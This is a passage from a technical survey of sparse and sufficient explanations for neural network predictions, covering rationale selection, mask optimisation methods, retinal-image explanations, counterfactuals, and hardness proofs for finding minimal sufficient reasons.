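A pixel can be half blurred, but a reader cannot make sense of a word that is 40% present. Masks for text should therefore be binary. A year before the work on images, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together to make predictions from a few words. A generator reads the whole text and picks some of the words, known as the rationale, and an encoder sees only those words and makes the prediction. With z as the binary mask, the training cost for a text with the correct answer y is

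‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The second term counts the selected words. The third counts the places where the selection starts or stops, which favours phrases over scattered words.

A binary mask has no useful gradient. A tiny change in the generator's weights either leaves the mask unchanged, so the slope is zero, or adds or removes a word, which is a jump where the slope is undefined. The usual solution is to keep each word with some probability π and minimise the average loss, which varies smoothly with π. However, a 300-word review has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible masks, so the average has to be estimated from random samples.

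To see what can go wrong, suppose there is only one word and the loss is g(z) = (z − 0.4)², which is 0.16 if the word is dropped (z = 0) and 0.36 if it is kept (z = 1). If the generator keeps the word with probability π, the average loss is 0.16 + 0.2π. Its slope is 0.2 everywhere, so the generator should always drop the word (π = 0).

Lei and colleagues used the REINFORCE estimator, which multiplies the loss of each sampled mask by the gradient of the log of its probability. At π = 0.5, a sample gives a gradient estimate of 0.72 if the word is kept and −0.32 if it is dropped. These average to exactly 0.2, the true gradient, so the estimator is unbiased, but each sample is far from that value. With hundreds of words, this noise makes training slow and unstable.

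The straight-through estimator is less noisy but biased. It draws a binary z as usual, then computes the gradient as if z were equal to π:

forward: z = 1 if u < π, otherwise 0, with u random between 0 and 1
backward: treat ∂z/∂π as 1

In the example, this gives a slope of g′(1) = 1.2 when the word is kept and g′(0) = −0.8 when it is dropped, or 2π − 0.8 on average. This average happens to be right at π = 0.5, but at π = 0.1 it is −0.6, which has the wrong sign. Training would settle at π = 0.4, keeping the word 40% of the time when it should never be kept. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) point out in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* that the bias arises because the gradient calculation leaves out the step from 0 to 1.

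Louizos and colleagues proposed the hard concrete distribution, which produces exact zeros and ones but also values in between. They designed it to switch off a network's own weights, but it works equally well for inputs. Each gate z comes from a uniform random number u:

s = sigmoid( (log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β )
z = min(1, max(0, s(ζ − γ) + γ))

The first line gives a number between 0 and 1. The trainable α shifts it up or down, and a small β pushes it towards 0 or 1. The second line stretches the range to run from γ to ζ, for instance from −0.1 to 1.1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With these limits, β = 0.5 and α = 1, a gate is exactly 0 in 23% of draws, exactly 1 in another 23%, and in between in the rest.

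Since the randomness comes only from u, ordinary gradients pass through both formulas to α. The probability that a gate is open also has a simple formula,

P(z ≠ 0) = sigmoid( log α − β log(−γ/ζ) )

Summing it over all gates gives the expected L0 count, so training can penalise the count itself and does not need the L1 penalty.

The gradient is now right on average, but only for the smoothed cost, which differs from the original because it allows fractional gates. In the one-word example, any z between 0 and 0.8 gives a lower cost than dropping the word, so training may favour a gate that is often partly open. A smaller β makes such values rarer but also makes the gradients less useful.

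Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, applied the same stretch-and-cut method to rationales, starting from another distribution (the Kumaraswamy, hence the name HardKuma). They also let the user set the share of words to keep. If R is the expected share and r the target, they solve

max over λ, min over the networks: prediction loss + λ(R − r)

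The penalty weight λ rises while the selection is too long and falls when it is too short, so nobody has to search for the right value.

Both groups used reviews from a beer website where people rate a beer's look, smell and palate separately. Neither system was trained on human rationales. For about 1,000 test reviews, people had marked which sentences discuss which aspect. The table gives the percentage of selected words that fall in the sentences marked for the relevant aspect, when each system keeps 13% or 14% of the words for look and 7% each for smell and palate.

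| Method | Look | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with the highest attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Lei and colleagues | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| Bastings and colleagues | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |

In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, these percentages measure plausibility, because they compare the selection with what people marked. The argument that the selection is faithful relies on the encoder never seeing the other words, but it is incomplete because the generator does see them.

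### Hiding the answer in the selection

The objective that Lei and colleagues minimise favours any selection from which the jointly trained encoder predicts well. If the generator kept a comma from every positive review and a full stop from every negative one, the encoder would learn this code and predict accurately from a single punctuation mark. The generator would already have classified the review, for reasons that the rationale does not show.

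The same problem can arise when the aim is to explain an existing network. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced L2X, which trains a selector to pick the k words that carry the most information about a network's output. The exact measure, mutual information, is intractable, because it requires the probability of each output given only the selected words. L2X therefore trains a second network g to estimate that probability, and maximises

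E[ log g(m ⊙ x, y) ]

over both the selector and g, where y is the explained network's output. To sample a word in a differentiable way, L2X adds random noise Gᵢ to each word's log probability and takes

Cᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ)

When the temperature τ is low (0.1 in the paper), one entry of C is close to 1 and the others are close to 0. For each word, the mask takes the largest value over k such draws. The same word can be drawn more than once, so the mask may cover fewer than k words in training.

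Chen and colleagues tested L2X on a network that classifies film reviews with an average length of 231 words. When they gave the network only the ten words that L2X had selected, with zeros in place of the rest, it assigned the same label as it had to the full review in 90.8% of cases. On images of the digits 3 and 8, four of 49 patches preserved the label in 95.8% of cases. The original network had never been trained with the selector, so it could not have learned a code in which selected commas and full stops stand for labels.

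This check misses a subtler form of leakage. Suppose a review praises the acting and complains about the plot, and the network labels it positive. The selector reads the whole review, so it can work out the label and then keep only the praise. The ten words would match the network's label without showing how the network weighed the praise against the complaints. Consistent with this, people who read only the ten words agreed with the network's label on 84.4% of reviews, slightly more than the 83.3% reported elsewhere for the full text.

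Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) that a selector trained together with the predictor can encode predictions in its choices. To prevent this, they train the predictor on random subsets of the input. The predictor then doesn't learn to treat a selected comma, for example, as a code for a prediction, so the selector gains nothing by using one.

Another remedy is to abandon joint training. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) describes one such method, FRESH, which scores the words with a standard attribution method, keeps either the top k words or the highest-scoring run of k consecutive words, and trains a new classifier on those alone. Training therefore doesn't reward the scoring step for developing a code. But the scores still come from a network that has read the full text, so the subtler form of leakage remains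 possible.

### Rate-distortion explanations and the Frank–Wolfe algorithm

Another way to stop a mask from exploiting its filler is to average over many fillers. Rate-distortion explanations, which Macdonald and other colleagues introduced in 2019, borrow this idea from communication theory. Alice has a picture that a network classifies as a monkey, and she may send Bob only a few of its pixels. Bob fills in the rest at random and runs the network. Alice should send the pixels that keep Bob's output closest to hers. The expected error is the distortion,

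D(s) = E[ (Φ(x) − Φ(s ⊙ x + (1 − s) ⊙ n))² ]

where Φ is the network's score for the class, s is the mask and n is random noise. The rate is the size of the mask, ‖s‖₁. Finding the smallest relevant set exactly is computationally hard, so the method searches for a good mask with continuous weights.

The Gaussian noise does not look like a photograph, so the objection about unnatural inputs still applies. A good image generator would provide a more realistic filler, but it might repaint a missing ear from the rest of the monkey's head. The ear would then seem not to matter even if the network relied on it.

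The original method minimised D(s) + λ‖s‖₁. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021), in *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*, replaced the penalty with a limit:

minimise D(s) subject to ‖s‖₁ ≤ k and 0 ≤ sᵢ ≤ 1

They solved it with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which dates from 1956. An ordinary gradient step could leave the allowed region and would then need a correction. Frank–Wolfe instead moves part of the way towards a corner of the region, so it never leaves. Each step has three parts:

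1. Compute the gradient of D at the current mask.
2. Find the corner v that the gradient favours most. For this region, v has a 1 at the k entries where the gradient is most negative and a 0 elsewhere. If fewer than k entries are negative, v has fewer ones.
3. Move to s + η(v − s), with a step size η between 0 and 1 that shrinks over time.

With five pixels and k = 2, every weight might start at 0.4, so that they sum to 2. If the gradient is (−3, −1, 0.5, −2, −0.2), raising the first and fourth weights would reduce the distortion fastest, so the corner is v = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0). With η = 0.5, the new mask is (0.7, 0.2, 0.2, 0.7, 0.2), which still sums to 2. Finding the corner takes little more than picking out the k most negative entries of the gradient.

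The limit applies to the total weight, not the L0 count, which is why all five pixels in the example can have non-zero weights. Frank–Wolfe tends to give sparse masks because every corner it moves towards is sparse, but it does not guarantee exactly k pixels.

Macdonald and colleagues tested the method on 50 handwritten digits (784 pixels each) and 50 colour photographs (150,528 values each). They ranked the pixels by weight, fixed more and more of them in that order, randomised the rest and measured the distortion. A mask optimised for one size, k, did well at that size and less well at others. Larger masks mostly added pixels to the smaller ones.

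Controlling the mask's size made it possible to solve the problem at many sizes and average the resulting masks. The experiments on photographs used 15 values of k from 2,000 to 50,000. The averaged mask had lower distortion than the penalised version at every size. The penalised mask was about as sparse as the mask for k = 2,000, but less concentrated on particular parts of the animal. For the digits, the differences were small.

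They also optimised the order of the pixels directly, which gave the best results on the digits. This method needs a matrix with one row and one column per input, which is about 23 billion entries for a photograph, so they did not run it on the larger images.

These comparisons favour rate-distortion methods because the test measures the quantity they minimise. Part of the gain over the penalised version comes from combining 15 solutions instead of using one. Searching over λ could also give the penalised version several masks, but it might skip some sizes.

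### Broken blood vessels in retinal images

When simplicity is measured by counting pixels, a connected line is as simple as the same number of scattered pixels. The difference matters in medicine, for example in retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies and a leading cause of childhood blindness. Doctors judge its severity by how wide and twisted the blood vessels in the retina are, which can't be seen in isolated pixels.

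*SSplain* (Sunger, Imbiriba and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations for a network that classifies the disease from images of the vessels on a black background. An existing method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient gave sparse maps that concentrated on the vessels but broke them into fragments. Extremal Perturbation, a successor to Fong and Vedaldi's masks, also highlighted disconnected regions and gave weight to the empty background.

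SSplain combines a limit on the number of pixels with a charge for roughness:

minimise loss(f(m ⊙ x), y) + λTV(m) subject to ‖m‖₀ ≤ k and 0 ≤ mᵢ ≤ 1

It also allows non-zero weights only on vessels. Sunger and colleagues handle the L0 limit directly, rather than replacing it with an L1 penalty, by using the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). This method splits the problem between three copies of the mask. Gradient descent adjusts the first copy to lower the loss and the roughness while keeping it near the other two. The second copy keeps the k largest weights and sets the others to zero, and the third clips every weight to the range from 0 to 1. ADMM keeps a running record of the differences between the copies and uses it to bring them closer together over 50 rounds. Because the problem is not convex, the result may not be the best possible mask.

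On 100 test images, SSplain's top-ranked pixels preserved the network's accuracy better than those of nine other methods. They also formed longer connected stretches and corresponded more closely to the wide and twisted vessels. Accuracy and connectedness were best when Sunger and colleagues used the pixel limit and the roughness penalty together. Some of SSplain's advantage comes from its rule about vessels, which the other methods did not have. The measures of vessel width and curvature are proxies for clinicians' judgement.

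SSplain's explanations are fairly long, since the default limit keeps half of all vessel pixels. Stricter limits lowered accuracy and broke up the vessels again. The network may depend on long stretches of vessel, in which case no mask with few pixels could be faithful. It would be better to count vessel segments than pixels.

### The fewest features to change

Deletion asks what would have to go for the prediction to fail. For a table of data such as a loan application, the natural version of this question is which features would have to change, and the answer is a counterfactual explanation. A sparse counterfactual changes as few features as possible:

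minimise ‖x′ − x‖₀ subject to f(x′) giving a different class

The new values need some restriction because small changes to an image can flip a prediction through noise that people cannot see. Such adversarial examples don't help a reader understand the prediction. Fong and Vedaldi found that their masks for adversarial images looked abnormal, and a classifier given only the masks could distinguish attacked images from clean ones 93.6% of the time.

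*Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) restricts the new values to those of a reference case, such as a typical applicant who gets a loan. Its Sparse Explanation Value is the smallest number of features that determines the decision, and it has two forms. The first counts how many of a rejected applicant's features must change to the reference values before the model accepts. The second starts from the reference case and counts how many of the applicant's own values are enough for a rejection. The first form corresponds to deletion and the second to preservation, with the reference case as the filler.

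Suppose a model rejects applicants who have either a short credit history or several late payments, and an applicant has both. Both features must change to reverse the decision, so the first value is 2. Either one alone is enough for a rejection, so the second value is 1. An applicant who wants to know what to fix needs the first answer, and a bank that has to give a reason could use the second.

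Sun and colleagues found that many models that use a large number of features still have low values, so most of their individual decisions have short explanations. They could also train models to have even lower values without losing accuracy. The lasso provides a different kind of simplicity by limiting the features a model uses across all cases. The explanations from Sun and colleagues are exact because they report what the model does on actual inputs. However, a mixture of two people's feature values may describe someone who could not exist, so the objection about unnatural inputs applies here too.

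### The same output by another route

A mask can preserve a network's output and still mislead about how the network produced it. To test this, Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, built an optimiser only to achieve a high insertion score. This score is the average probability of the class as pixels are added to a blank image in order of importance. The optimiser finds a nested series of masks, from small to large, and averages them into one ranking.

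They then checked whether the score depended on the parts of the network that produced the original prediction. The late layers of an image network have several hundred or more channels, each responding to some feature of the image. Zhang and McMillan switched off channels one at a time, always choosing the one that lowered the class probability most, until the probability on the original image had halved. They measured the insertion score again with those channels still off. The ratio ρ is this new score divided by the original one. A high ρ suggests that the network can reach the same answer on the masked images through different channels.

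The table shows results for 3,000 ImageNet photographs on two standard networks. Grad-CAM is a common method that uses activations and gradients.

| Method | Insertion, VGG16 | ρ, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | ρ, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.433 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.473 | 0.368 | 0.516 | 0.408 |
| Unrestricted optimiser | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.822 |
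| With ClipGrad, strict version | 0.512 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.422 |
| With ClipGrad, looser version | 0.566 | 0.423 | 0.626 | 0.458 |

The unrestricted optimiser had by far the highest insertion scores, and it kept about 80% of its score when the channels were switched off. Switching off the same number of random channels made almost no difference for any method, so the drop in the other rows comes from losing those particular channels. The optimiser also failed a simpler test, in which it was given a black image and a target class. On each convolutional network, it produced an input that the network put in the target class for at least 92.8% of the classes tried. A black image contains no evidence for any class, so the optimiser must have created that evidence.

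Their remedy, ClipGrad, changes the gradient as it passes back through the network during optimisation. At each layer, it sets to zero any part of the gradient that would move an activation further from its value on the original image. A looser version blocks only steps that would switch on units that were inactive on the original image. Both versions brought ρ down to the range of established methods and still had higher insertion scores than Grad-CAM. The success rate on black images fell to 0.4% or less.

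Extremal Perturbation has a low ρ, so these results do not show that established mask methods reach the prediction through different internal activations to the same degree. But a high insertion score cannot rule this out, and neither can ρ alone. A third version of ClipGrad had an ordinary ρ of 0.424 on VGG16 but still produced the requested class from a black image 95.2% of the time. Zhang and McMillan add that every masked image changes the network's internal activations to some extent, and that no threshold marks where such a change makes an explanation wrong. All their experiments used image classifiers, so they do not show how often word selectors have the same fault.

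## Proofs that the smallest explanation is hard to find, from 2020

A mask shows that some features are enough for a prediction when one filler, or a random one, replaces the rest. A sufficient reason meets a stricter requirement. It is a set of features whose actual values guarantee the same prediction whatever values the other features take. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) imagine a journal whose software rejects any paper with more than ten pages and a font size below 11 points. Those two facts are a sufficient reason for the rejection, because nothing else in the paper could have changed it.

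The full set of features is always a sufficient reason, but it is useless as an explanation, so the aim is to find a small set. Several groups have proved that, under standard assumptions about computation, no fast algorithm can reliably find one for neural networks.

### Subset-minimal and smallest reasons

A sufficient reason is subset-minimal if no smaller set inside it is also sufficient. It is smallest, or cardinally minimal, if no sufficient reason anywhere has fewer features. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, show the difference with a function of three yes-or-no features:

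f = x₁ or (x₂ and x₃), at the input (1, 1, 1)

The output is 1. Fixing x₁ = 1 guarantees that output, and so does fixing both x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 1. Neither x₂ nor x₃ is enough alone, since the output is 0 when the other two features are 0. The set {x₂, x₃} is therefore subset-minimal, but the smallest reason is {x₁}.

Greedy deletion is the obvious way to look for a small reason. It starts with every feature fixed, frees them one at a time, and fixes a feature again if freeing it breaks the guarantee. If it frees x₁ first, the guarantee still holds because of x₂ and x₃. It must then keep both, so it stops at {x₂, x₃}. If it frees x₂ first, it can free x₃ as well and stops at {x₁}. The gap can be much larger. For the function "x₁, or all of x₂ to x₁₀₀", freeing x₁ first leaves 99 features instead of one.

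The smallest reason may not be unique. If a model outputs the majority value of 21 binary features and all of them are 1, any 11 are enough to determine the output, so there are 352,716 equally small reasons. A user who sees only one of them could easily think that the other ten features did not matter.

### NP, coNP and the second level

Complexity theory sorts problems by how quickly the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. A problem is in P if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps for an input of size n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

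NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a given logical formula true. One such choice proves that the answer is yes, although finding it may mean trying all 2ⁿ combinations for a formula with n variables. coNP contains the problems for which every no answer has such a proof. Deciding whether a formula is true for all values is a coNP problem, because a single choice of values that makes the formula false proves that the answer is no.

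Problems in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ, have the form "is there a choice such that, for every response, some condition holds?" A yes answer has no obvious short proof, because even when the choice is known, one must still check that the condition holds for every response.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most researchers believe that P, NP and Σ₂ᵖ are all different. If so, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve a problem that is complete for NP, coNP or Σ₂ᵖ. Even a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly probably couldn't solve Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems in polynomial time.

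### Perceptrons, decision trees and deeper networks

Barceló and colleagues classified four questions about a prediction for three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs. A perceptron, a network without hidden layers, compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold.

| Question | Perceptron | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
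| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most k features change the output? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| How many inputs that share these feature values get output 1? | #P-complete | polynomial | #P-complete |

The class #P in the last row is the counting version of NP, and its complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones.

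Perceptrons are easy to explain because each feature contributes separately. Suppose the output is 1 when 5x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ is at least 7, and all four features are 1. At worst, a feature that isn't fixed becomes 0 and its weight drops out of the sum, so it is best to fix the features with the largest weights first. Fixing x₁ guarantees a sum of only 5, but fixing x₁ and x₂ guarantees 8, so they are a smallest sufficient reason.

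To check whether fixing a set of features guarantees a decision tree's prediction, one can follow both branches wherever the tree tests a feature outside the set and see whether all the leaves reached agree. But finding the smallest such set is NP-complete, even though people often recommend decision trees because they are readable.

For a multilayer network, even checking whether one set is a sufficient reason is hard, because the network can compute any logical formula. With inputs of 0 and 1, a unit that computes max(0, 1 − x) acts as "not", and one that computes max(0, x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) acts as "and". If a network built this way outputs 1 for some input, the empty set is a sufficient reason for that output exactly when the formula is true for all inputs. Deciding whether a formula is true for all inputs is the standard coNP-complete problem.

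Checking a set of features means deciding whether the output stays the same for all values of the other features. The search adds another quantifier, because it must decide whether there is a set of k features that passes this check. In the 300-word review, there are 4,455,100 sets of three words, and each leaves about 2.5 × 10⁸⁹ ways to keep or delete the other 297. A single combination that changes the output proves that a set fails, but there is no known short proof that works for every set that succeeds.

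A problem of this form could still have a shortcut that makes it easy. Barceló and colleagues rule that out, under the usual assumptions, by translating a known Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem into a network. In that problem, a formula is true whenever all the conditions in a given list hold, and the question is whether some k of those conditions are enough. A sufficient reason for the network could also fix variables outside the list, which the original problem does not allow. To prevent this, they make k + 1 copies of the formula, each with its own copy of the outside variables, and require all the copies to be true at once. A set of k features can fix outside variables in at most k copies, so the listed conditions alone must make at least one copy true.

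The hardness results hold for networks with only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues proposed computational difficulty as a formal measure of how interpretable a type of model is, but they do not claim it is the right one. Their table gives no clear ranking of perceptrons and decision trees.

### Allowing some exceptions

A guarantee for every replacement often needs a long reason, because one strange input can break it. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, instead ask that the output stay the same with probability at least δ:

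P( f(y) = f(x) | y agrees with x on S ) ≥ δ

Here S is the chosen set of features, and each feature outside S is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the function "x₁, or both x₂ and x₃" at (1, 1, 1), the probability that the output is 1 is 5/8 if nothing is fixed, 3/4 if only x₂ is fixed, and 1 if x₁ is fixed. With δ = 0.6, the smallest reason is the empty set, because 5/8 is already above 0.6.

Wäldchen and colleagues proved that deciding whether any set of at most k features reaches the threshold is NP^PP-complete for any δ that is at least ½ and below 1. The problem combines a search with a count, as Koriche and colleagues had also found for their linear explanations. The count is hard only because the true probability may be extremely close to δ. If either answer is acceptable when the probability lies between δ − γ and δ, random sampling is enough. A sample of 2 ln(3)/γ² inputs gives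 the right answer at least two-thirds of the time. For γ = 0.05, that is 879 runs of the network, however many features the input has. Repeating the test makes errors as rare as one likes.

The search remains hard even with this relaxation. An algorithm can achieve a factor of n by returning all n features, since the full set is at most n times as large as any non-empty reason. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of n^(1−α), for any α above 0, unless P = NP. With n = 10,000 and α = 0.1, that factor is about 4,000, which illustrates how weak a guarantee the theorem excludes, although the theorem itself concerns growth as n increases.

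The proof builds a satisfiability problem into the function to be explained. The function outputs 1 if a formula is true or if a large set of extra features are all 1, and the input to be explained is all ones. If some choice of values satisfies the formula, fixing a few features is enough to make the output very likely to be 1. If none does, only the extra features can produce a 1, and one has to fix nearly all of them. There can be far more extra features than formula variables, so even a rough estimate of the smallest reason's size would show whether the formula is satisfiable.

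This works with random values because each variable in the formula is true only when a whole group of input features is 1. If the group is left free, its random values almost certainly include a 0, which makes the variable false. Fixing all the features in the group at 1 makes it true. Choosing which groups to fix is therefore the same as choosing values for the formula's variables.

### Fixed fillers and approximation

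*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) extended these results from yes-or-no inputs to continuous ones and compared three definitions of sufficiency. Under standard assumptions, its theorem rules out the approximation factors in the last column for any ε above 0.

| Type of reason | Values of the other features | Finding the smallest reason | Excluded factor |
|---|---|---|---|
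| Baseline | one fixed filler | NP-complete | n^(1−ε) |
| Probabilistic | random draws | NP^PP-hard | n^(1−ε) |
| Robust | anything within a given region | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | n^(½−ε) |

The exponent for robust reasons is lower because the translation by Barceló and colleagues copies variables. This copying can turn n features into as many as n², which halves the exponent.

The appendix to *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* restates the theorem with an exponent of ½ − ε for all three types, but its lemmas for baseline and probabilistic reasons give 1 − ε. The lemma for probabilistic reasons follows from the theorem of Wäldchen and colleagues. The proof for baseline reasons has a gap. It starts from the problem of finding the largest clique in a graph (the largest group of nodes that are all connected to each other) and treats the nodes outside the clique as the sufficient reason. Approximation factors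 do not carry over from a set to its complement. In a graph of 1,000 nodes with a largest clique of 500, an algorithm that returns a single node is wrong by a factor of 500. But the corresponding reason has 999 features instead of 500, a factor of about two.

The stated bound for baseline reasons is still correct, because the construction with extra features proves it directly. If the filler is all zeros, every free variable is false, and the groups are unnecessary. A small reason exists if the formula is satisfiable, and otherwise a reason has to include all the extra features.

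With a fixed filler, checking a set takes a single run of the network, but the problem remains hard. A fixed filler also removes a useful property of strict sufficient reasons. Their guarantee covers all possible values of the unfixed features, so fixing another feature can never break it. Greedy deletion therefore always ends at a subset-minimal reason, provided that one can check each set. With a filler or random values, fixing another feature can make a set worse at preserving the output. Bassan, Huang and Katz give the example "x₁ or x₂" at the input (0, 1). When both inputs are random, the output is 1 with probability ¾. Fixing x₁ at its actual value of 0 lowers this to ½.

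As a result, even a subset-minimal reason can be hard to find. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove this for networks and for ensembles of trees when the features outside the reason can take their values from only one reference input. They also cite a proof by Arenas and colleagues that finding subset-minimal probabilistic reasons is NP-hard for single decision trees. A weaker goal is a locally minimal reason, where removing any single feature invalidates the reason but removing several at once might not. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) shows that one can find locally minimal reasons in polynomial time for decision trees and several related classifiers.

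*Unifying Formal Explanations* also states that no bounded approximation exists for the smallest reason, even with one reference input. This needs qualifying because the full set of n features is always within a factor of n of any non-empty reason.

### One set of features for all inputs

The same paper has good news about global explanations, which use one set of features for all inputs. A global reason S has to satisfy

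average over x of P( f(z) = f(x) | z agrees with x on S ) ≥ δ

where x and z come from the same distribution. In other words, two inputs that share the values of the features in S should usually get the same output.

Adding a feature to S can never lower this average. If p is the probability of output 1 given the values in S, two random inputs with those values get the same output with probability p² + (1 − p)². Fixing another feature splits p into two or more values whose average is still p. Since the curve p² + (1 − p)² bends upwards, the average agreement stays the same or rises. For "x₁ or x₂" with equally likely inputs, the average is 0.625 with no features, 0.75 with x₁ and 1 with both, although fixing x₁ lowered the probability for the single input (0, 1).

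Greedy deletion therefore again finds a subset-minimal global reason. If a fixed data set stands in for the distribution, this takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network, because each check only has to compare pairs of examples. If the features are also independent, adding features greedily comes within a constant factor of the smallest global reason for a given data set. Independence is a strong assumption, since neighbouring pixels depend heavily on each other, as do the words in a sentence.

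A global reason also doesn't explain individual decisions. It might show that a bank's model relies on income, debt and credit history across all its customers, but a rejected applicant wants to know which of these decided their own application, and that is still hard to find.

### What the proofs mean in practice

All these hardness theorems concern the worst case. They show that every fast algorithm fails on some networks and inputs, and the proofs build such networks out of logical formulas. The theorems do not establish whether trained networks are much easier to explain. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that people regularly solve NP-hard optimisation problems in practice, and conclude that anything better than a heuristic will need further restrictions on the problem. The rate-distortion mask from their companion paper, *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*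 (2019), is one such heuristic.

The theorems also concern guarantees, so they do not contradict mask optimisation, which does not guarantee the smallest mask. But if a fast method that works for every network is said to find the smallest sufficient reason, that claim is almost certainly wrong. The method may instead find a subset-minimal reason, which in the example with 100 features could be 99 times as long as the smallest one.

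Small problems can still be solved. If an image has 49 patches and the filler is fixed, there are 211,876 ways to keep four of them, and a computer can try them all. Grouping pixels into patches is a common way to reduce the number of features to this range, but it makes the explanation coarser.

### Training a network to give its own reasons

Bassan, Eliav and Gur avoid the search by changing the network, as Ross and colleagues did with their gradient penalty. In their method, sufficient subset training (SST), the network has two outputs that share the same hidden layers. One, h₁(x), is the usual prediction. The other, h₂(x), gives each input feature a score between 0 and 1, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the reason S. During training, each input passes through the network twice:

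1. The network computes a prediction and a reason from the full input.
2. It makes a second prediction from an input that keeps the features in S and replaces the others.

Training minimises the sum of three losses:

L = L_pred + λ L_faith + ξ ‖h₂(x)‖₁

L_pred is the ordinary classification error. L_faith is the cross-entropy between the second prediction and the class the network chose for the full input, so it is low when S is enough to preserve that class. The last term is an L1 penalty on the scores, which keeps S small. Bassan, Eliav and Gur set λ to 1 and searched for the best ξ.

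The replacement values are fixed for baseline reasons and random for probabilistic ones. For robust reasons, an adversarial attack changes each pixel outside S by at most 0.12 to try to overturn the prediction.

The table compares robust SST with three methods that search for a reason after ordinary training. Anchors is a later method by the creators of LIME, SIS looks for "sufficient input subsets", and the gradient search is Fong and Vedaldi's. "Size" is the average percentage of the input included in the reason, and "holds" is the percentage of test images whose prediction the reason preserved under attack.

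| Method | MNIST size | MNIST holds | CIFAR-10 size | CIFAR-10 holds | ImageNet size | ImageNet holds | ImageNet seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 8.98 | 97.5 | 20.88 | 86.5 | 20.29 | 88.9 | 119 |
| SIS | 2.35 | 98.1 | 0.87 | 84.6 | 0.15 | 77.3 | 262 |
| Gradient search | 40.36 | 97.6 | 60.70 | 92.4 | 78.97 | 90.9 | 267 |
| SST | 1.42 | 99.3 | 12.99 | 90.4 | 0.46 | 80.9 | about 0.0001 |

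SST did best on both measures for handwritten digits, where its reasons averaged about 11 of 784 pixels. On the photographs, it was a compromise between the short but less reliable reasons from SIS and the long ones from the gradient search. Its main advantage is speed, because the model outputs the reason along with the prediction. Compared with ordinary training, SST raised accuracy by 0.15 percentage points on MNIST but lowered it by 1.96 on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet.

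Training with SST takes longer, about 80 hours on ImageNet compared with 21 for an ordinary network. At 262 seconds per explanation, SIS could have explained roughly 800 images in the extra time, so SST saves time overall only for a system that has to explain many predictions.

The reasons for text were much longer. With a fixed filler, the reasons for film reviews covered 29% of the text, or about 87 words of a 300-word review, and preserved the label in 98.1% of cases. With random replacements, they covered 50%, or about 149 words, and preserved the label in 95.7% of cases. Anchors gave reasons covering about 1% of the text, which held in 89.1% of cases with random replacements but only 39.6% with the fixed filler. It timed out on a fifth of the reviews. SST lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on each text task.

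With random replacements, the reasons for text covered 50% of the input for film reviews and 54% for a second task. The penalty may have been too weak there for the network to learn which words mattered. In a test on MNIST, Bassan, Eliav and Gur found that the reasons covered half the image when the penalty weight ξ was close to zero. They explain that the scores then hardly change from their random starting values, about half of which are above the threshold.

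A reason that holds for one type of replacement may fail for another. The MNIST network trained against attacks kept its prediction 99.3% of the time under attack, but only 11.8% of the time when all the pixels outside the reason turned black, which is about the rate of random guessing among ten digits. The 11 pixels are therefore enough only if the rest of the image stays almost as it was. Some of the network's stability under attack probably comes from its training, whichever pixels it selects. The network trained with black pixels kept its prediction at least 96.5% of the time on all three tests, but its reasons were 17 times as long.

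SST does not overcome the hardness theorems, since it guarantees neither that a reason is the smallest nor that it is sufficient. A failed attack is evidence, but not proof, that no nearby input changes the prediction. The comparison with the other methods also involves different networks, because SST trains its own network to have short reasons and cannot explain an existing one. SST trains the selection and the prediction together, so with a fixed filler the selection can carry a hidden code for the prediction, as it can in jointly trained word selectors.

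## How bilevel problems are solved and what that costs

Most of the methods described so far have a penalty weight that someone must set. Choosing it by the error on held-out data, as Tibshirani did for the lasso, is the oldest link between sparsity and bilevel optimisation. Bertrand, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Differentiation for Fast Hyperparameter Selection in Non-Smooth Convex Learning*, write the problem in a form that for the lasso amounts to

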